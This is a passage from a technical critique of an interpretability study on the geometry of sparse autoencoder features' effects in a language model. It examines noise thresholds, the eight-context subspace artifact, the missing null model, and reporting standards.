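| Directed ray | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
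| Axis or mixture | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

Among the value-like features that passed the evidence gates, 14.0% had low-dimensional effects in the ReLU SAE, 36.3% in the TopK SAE and 30.3% in the Matryoshka SAE. As shares of all selected features, the figures are 8.4%, 15.0% and 14.5%. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features that passed were rays.

Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as predominantly diffuse. This is true of 74 of the 80 pointer-like features that received a shape or a diffuse label. The other 159 are undefined, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their claims to them. Their plots also omit undefined features, so the plots for pointer-like effects show only a third of the pointer-like features.

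Hoang and colleagues attribute the diffuse effects to the changing answers, since a copying feature should promote a different word in each prompt. That is reasonable, but the labels can't distinguish it from noise, whereas grouping the contexts by their correct answer could. If the explanation is right, the feature's effects should be more similar between two prompts with the answer "apple" than between prompts with different answers. Shuffling the answers among the contexts would show how large a difference arises by chance.

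### A cut-off that removes only exact zeros

FEGA's cut-off for a non-zero effect, a length of $10^{-12}$, is far below bfloat16's rounding error, as noted earlier. Suppose rounding moves one coordinate of the final activation by a single step of 0.0078, and that coordinate's weights to the 256,000 tokens have a typical size of 0.05. The logit effect then has a length of

$$0.0078 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{256{,}000} \approx 0.2$$

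which is 200 billion times the cut-off. The weight of 0.05 is invented, but no realistic value would bring the effect anywhere near $10^{-12}$. The filter therefore removes contexts where the output didn't change at all and keeps those where only rounding changed it.

This weakens the gate for zero effects, because contexts that contain only rounding error count towards the 70% that must remain.

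The study's counts suggest that the filter rarely mattered. Hoang and colleagues write that they required at least eight active contexts, but in their results table they attribute the same exclusions to fewer than eight valid non-zero effects. A context in which the feature is active but ablation changes nothing meets the first requirement and not the second. Yet both descriptions leave exactly 7,715, 1,167 and 1,750 features. If both are literally correct, neither the zero filter nor the 30% gate, which the appendix puts in the same category, excluded any feature that had at least eight active contexts. One of the descriptions may just be imprecise, but with such a low cut-off the literal reading is plausible.

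Rounding error could also help explain why rays are so rare. The ray test needs effects at least twice as long as the noise, and the study doesn't report how many features meet that condition. The reason matters for steering, because a fixed steering vector will be unreliable if a feature's true effects point in different directions. Amplifying the feature could work well if its effects agree but are too small to measure in bfloat16. Repeating the analysis in float32 on a few hundred features would show which explanation is more common.

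### Eight noise effects pass as a subspace

A more serious weakness is that any cloud of exactly eight effects automatically passes two of the four thresholds for an eight-dimensional subspace. Eight vectors span at most eight dimensions, so the kernel for eight contexts has at most eight non-zero eigenvalues, and FEGA counts the ninth as zero. The other two thresholds only require the cloud to be spread out enough.

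Take eight noise effects that are all at right angles. Their kernel is the identity matrix, and all its eigenvalues are 1.

| Threshold for eight dimensions | Required | Eight noise effects |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the first eight dimensions | at least 90% | 100% |
| Share of the eighth dimension | at least 1% | 12.5% |
| Participation ratio | at least 5 | 8 |
| Ninth eigenvalue divided by the eighth | at most 0.6 | 0 |

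This cloud meets none of the earlier tests' criteria. Its ray concentration is 0, its first dimension holds 12.5% of the squared length, below the 80% required for an axis, and no two effects are similar enough to form a group. Subspaces of two, three and four dimensions hold 25%, 37.5% and 50%. FEGA would therefore label the noise an eight-dimensional subspace.

This calculation uses only the published thresholds. Hoang and colleagues didn't report such a case, and the number of affected labels is unknown.

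Real noise comes close enough to right angles for the argument to hold. *Peter Hall's work on high-dimensional data and classification* (2016) summarises a 2005 result by Hall, Marron and Neeman that small samples of high-dimensional noise are almost orthogonal even under quite weak assumptions. Rounding noise in the logits may be concentrated in fewer dimensions than the model has, but it doesn't need many. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* gives an approximation for the participation ratio that an analyst will measure with $P$ contexts and $Q$ recorded neurons:

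$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

In a language model the analyst can read every coordinate, so the $1/Q$ term drops out. This leaves:

| True participation ratio | 8 contexts | 32 contexts | 64 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 6.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 24.2 | 39.0 |
| 2,304 | 8.0 | 31.6 | 62.3 |

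The approximation assumes large samples, so the column for eight contexts is rough. That column implies that noise with a true participation ratio above about 13 would typically pass the threshold of 5. Eight contexts also provide little information about dimension, because a cloud that uses 100 dimensions looks almost the same as one that uses 2,304.

Perfectly orthogonal noise fails with nine contexts, because eight dimensions hold only 89% of the squared length and the ninth eigenvalue equals the eighth. Noise that lies in fewer dimensions can still pass with more contexts, and noise confined to eight equal dimensions would pass with all 64 contexts.

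FEGA does limit the confidence in such labels. With 8 to 31 contexts, a subspace can be rated "exploratory" at best. A leave-one-out check should lower this to "unstable", because the seven remaining effects can't span eight dimensions. But the label itself stays, and the published tables count labels without separating them by confidence.

The tables also group subspaces of three, four and eight dimensions together. These make up 57% to 74% of the low-dimensional value-like features, depending on the SAE, so the problem could affect anywhere from none of the low-dimensional labels to well over half. The count may also include subspaces that narrowly failed the strict test, since the tables have no separate column for them.

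### Unequal numbers of contexts

The weakness matters most when comparing groups of features with different numbers of contexts. Pointer-like features are active in at least 90% of 50,000 prompts, so nearly all should have the full 64 contexts. Value-like features can have anywhere from 8 to 64, and the high exclusion rates suggest that many are near the low end. Features with fewer contexts get an eight-dimensional label much more easily, even if the two kinds of feature behave identically.

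The three SAEs follow the pattern that this would produce:

| SAE | Value-like features excluded | Low-dimensional among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 40% | 14.0% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 52% | 30.3% |
| TopK | 59% | 36.3% |

The SAEs whose features more often had too few contexts also have more low-dimensional effects among the features that remained. Three SAEs would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and their designs differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that the number of contexts matters. A direct test would be to pick eight contexts at random for every feature, including pointer-like ones, and repeat the classification. If the gap between the groups shrank sharply, the number of contexts would explain much of it. However, effects measured in eight contexts span at most eight dimensions, so even evenly spread noise could be classed as low-dimensional. Repeating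 the comparison with 32 contexts for every feature that has them would avoid this problem.

Correcting the participation ratio would help too. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* removes the small-sample bias by leaving out the terms in which a context is multiplied by itself. For Llama 3's activations on sentences in nine languages, the corrected estimate hardly changed with sample size, while the usual estimate was much too low when only a tenth of the 483 sentences per language were used.

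Noise biases the estimate in the opposite direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows that evenly spread noise adds the same variance to every direction and so makes a cloud look higher-dimensional than it is. The noise variance differed by a factor of 700 between the models it compares, so a single correction would not have worked for all of them. To correct for the noise, the paper estimates each point twice, from separate halves of the data, and calculates the participation ratio from the covariance between the two estimates. For an effect cloud, this means measuring every context twice with independent noise.

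### The control that the labels lack

Hoang and colleagues did run a careful control for a different claim. They ablated at once all the features selected for a task and measured the model's accuracy on prompts it had answered correctly. They repeated this with 20 random sets of other features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire.

The selected feature sets clearly matter for these tasks, since ablating them lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets did in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The smallest drop was 4.3 percentage points, for copying in the ReLU SAE, and the largest was 82.1 points, for PrOntoQA in the Matryoshka SAE. On Word Content, ablating the nine selected TopK features cut accuracy to 18.4%, while ablating random sets left it at 93.6% on average.

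That result is weak evidence about the shape of any one feature's effects. The accuracy test removes several features at once, and a feature can contribute to a large joint effect even if its own effect is close to the noise. The test also adds the SAE's reconstruction error back into the activations, while the geometric analysis leaves it out, so the two start from different activations.

Hoang and colleagues report no null model for the geometry labels, so the 14.0%, 36.3% and 30.3% have no baseline. If random interventions also produced low-dimensional labels 30% of the time, the TopK and Matryoshka results would be unremarkable. If they did so only 1% of the time, all three results would be impressive.

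The equal-length controls described earlier would provide the baseline if they used the same contexts, bfloat16 arithmetic and thresholds. Using another active feature as the control would test whether the shape is specific to the feature under study, while using a random vector would test the weaker claim that it is specific to SAE features. Either control would also have the eight-context problem, because its clouds would have as many contexts as the real ones.

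### What a report should state

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, finds that the field still lacks standard evaluation methods and reporting practices, and that many papers omit adequate baselines. Others have proposed parts of a standard. The checklist in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) asks whether an effect is clearly larger than the normal variation, and whether the paper explains which variation its error bars cover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends declaring which questions an explanation should answer, then reporting its remaining error and uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to justify their analysis settings and show how results change with intervention strength.

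*Position* (2026) argues that papers making causal claims should disclose the assumptions behind them. One such assumption is that an ablation effect of zero means the information is absent, but this fails when the network spreads the information over many parts.

For an analysis of rescaled small effects, a report should cover at least the following:

| What to state | Hoang and colleagues' study |
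|---|---|
| Scope | one model, one layer, three SAEs, five tasks with structured prompts |
| How features were chosen | activity in at least 90% of prompts, or a positive entry in the RAVEL mask |
| Contexts per feature | 8 to 64 for a shape label; distribution not reported |
| Intervention and baseline | one feature set to zero, compared with the full SAE reconstruction |
| Numerical precision | bfloat16 for the model, float64 for the geometry |
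| Noise floor | not reported |
| Cut-off | length of $10^{-12}$ in logit space |
| Retained share | at least 70% per feature; individual shares not reported |
| Rescaling and inner product | each effect divided by its length; ordinary cosines between uncentred logit effects |
| Magnitudes | coefficient of variation, with a flag above 1.00; number of flagged features not reported |
| Shape tests | formulas, thresholds and order all published |
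| Null model for the shapes | none reported |
| Stability | resampling of the same contexts; counts by confidence level not reported |
| Value-like features without a shape or diffuse label | 8,750 excluded and 5,960 undefined, out of 19,382 |
| Pointer-like features without a shape or diffuse label | 159 undefined, out of 239 |
| Result most sensitive to the processing | subspaces of three or more dimensions, especially in clouds of eight contexts |
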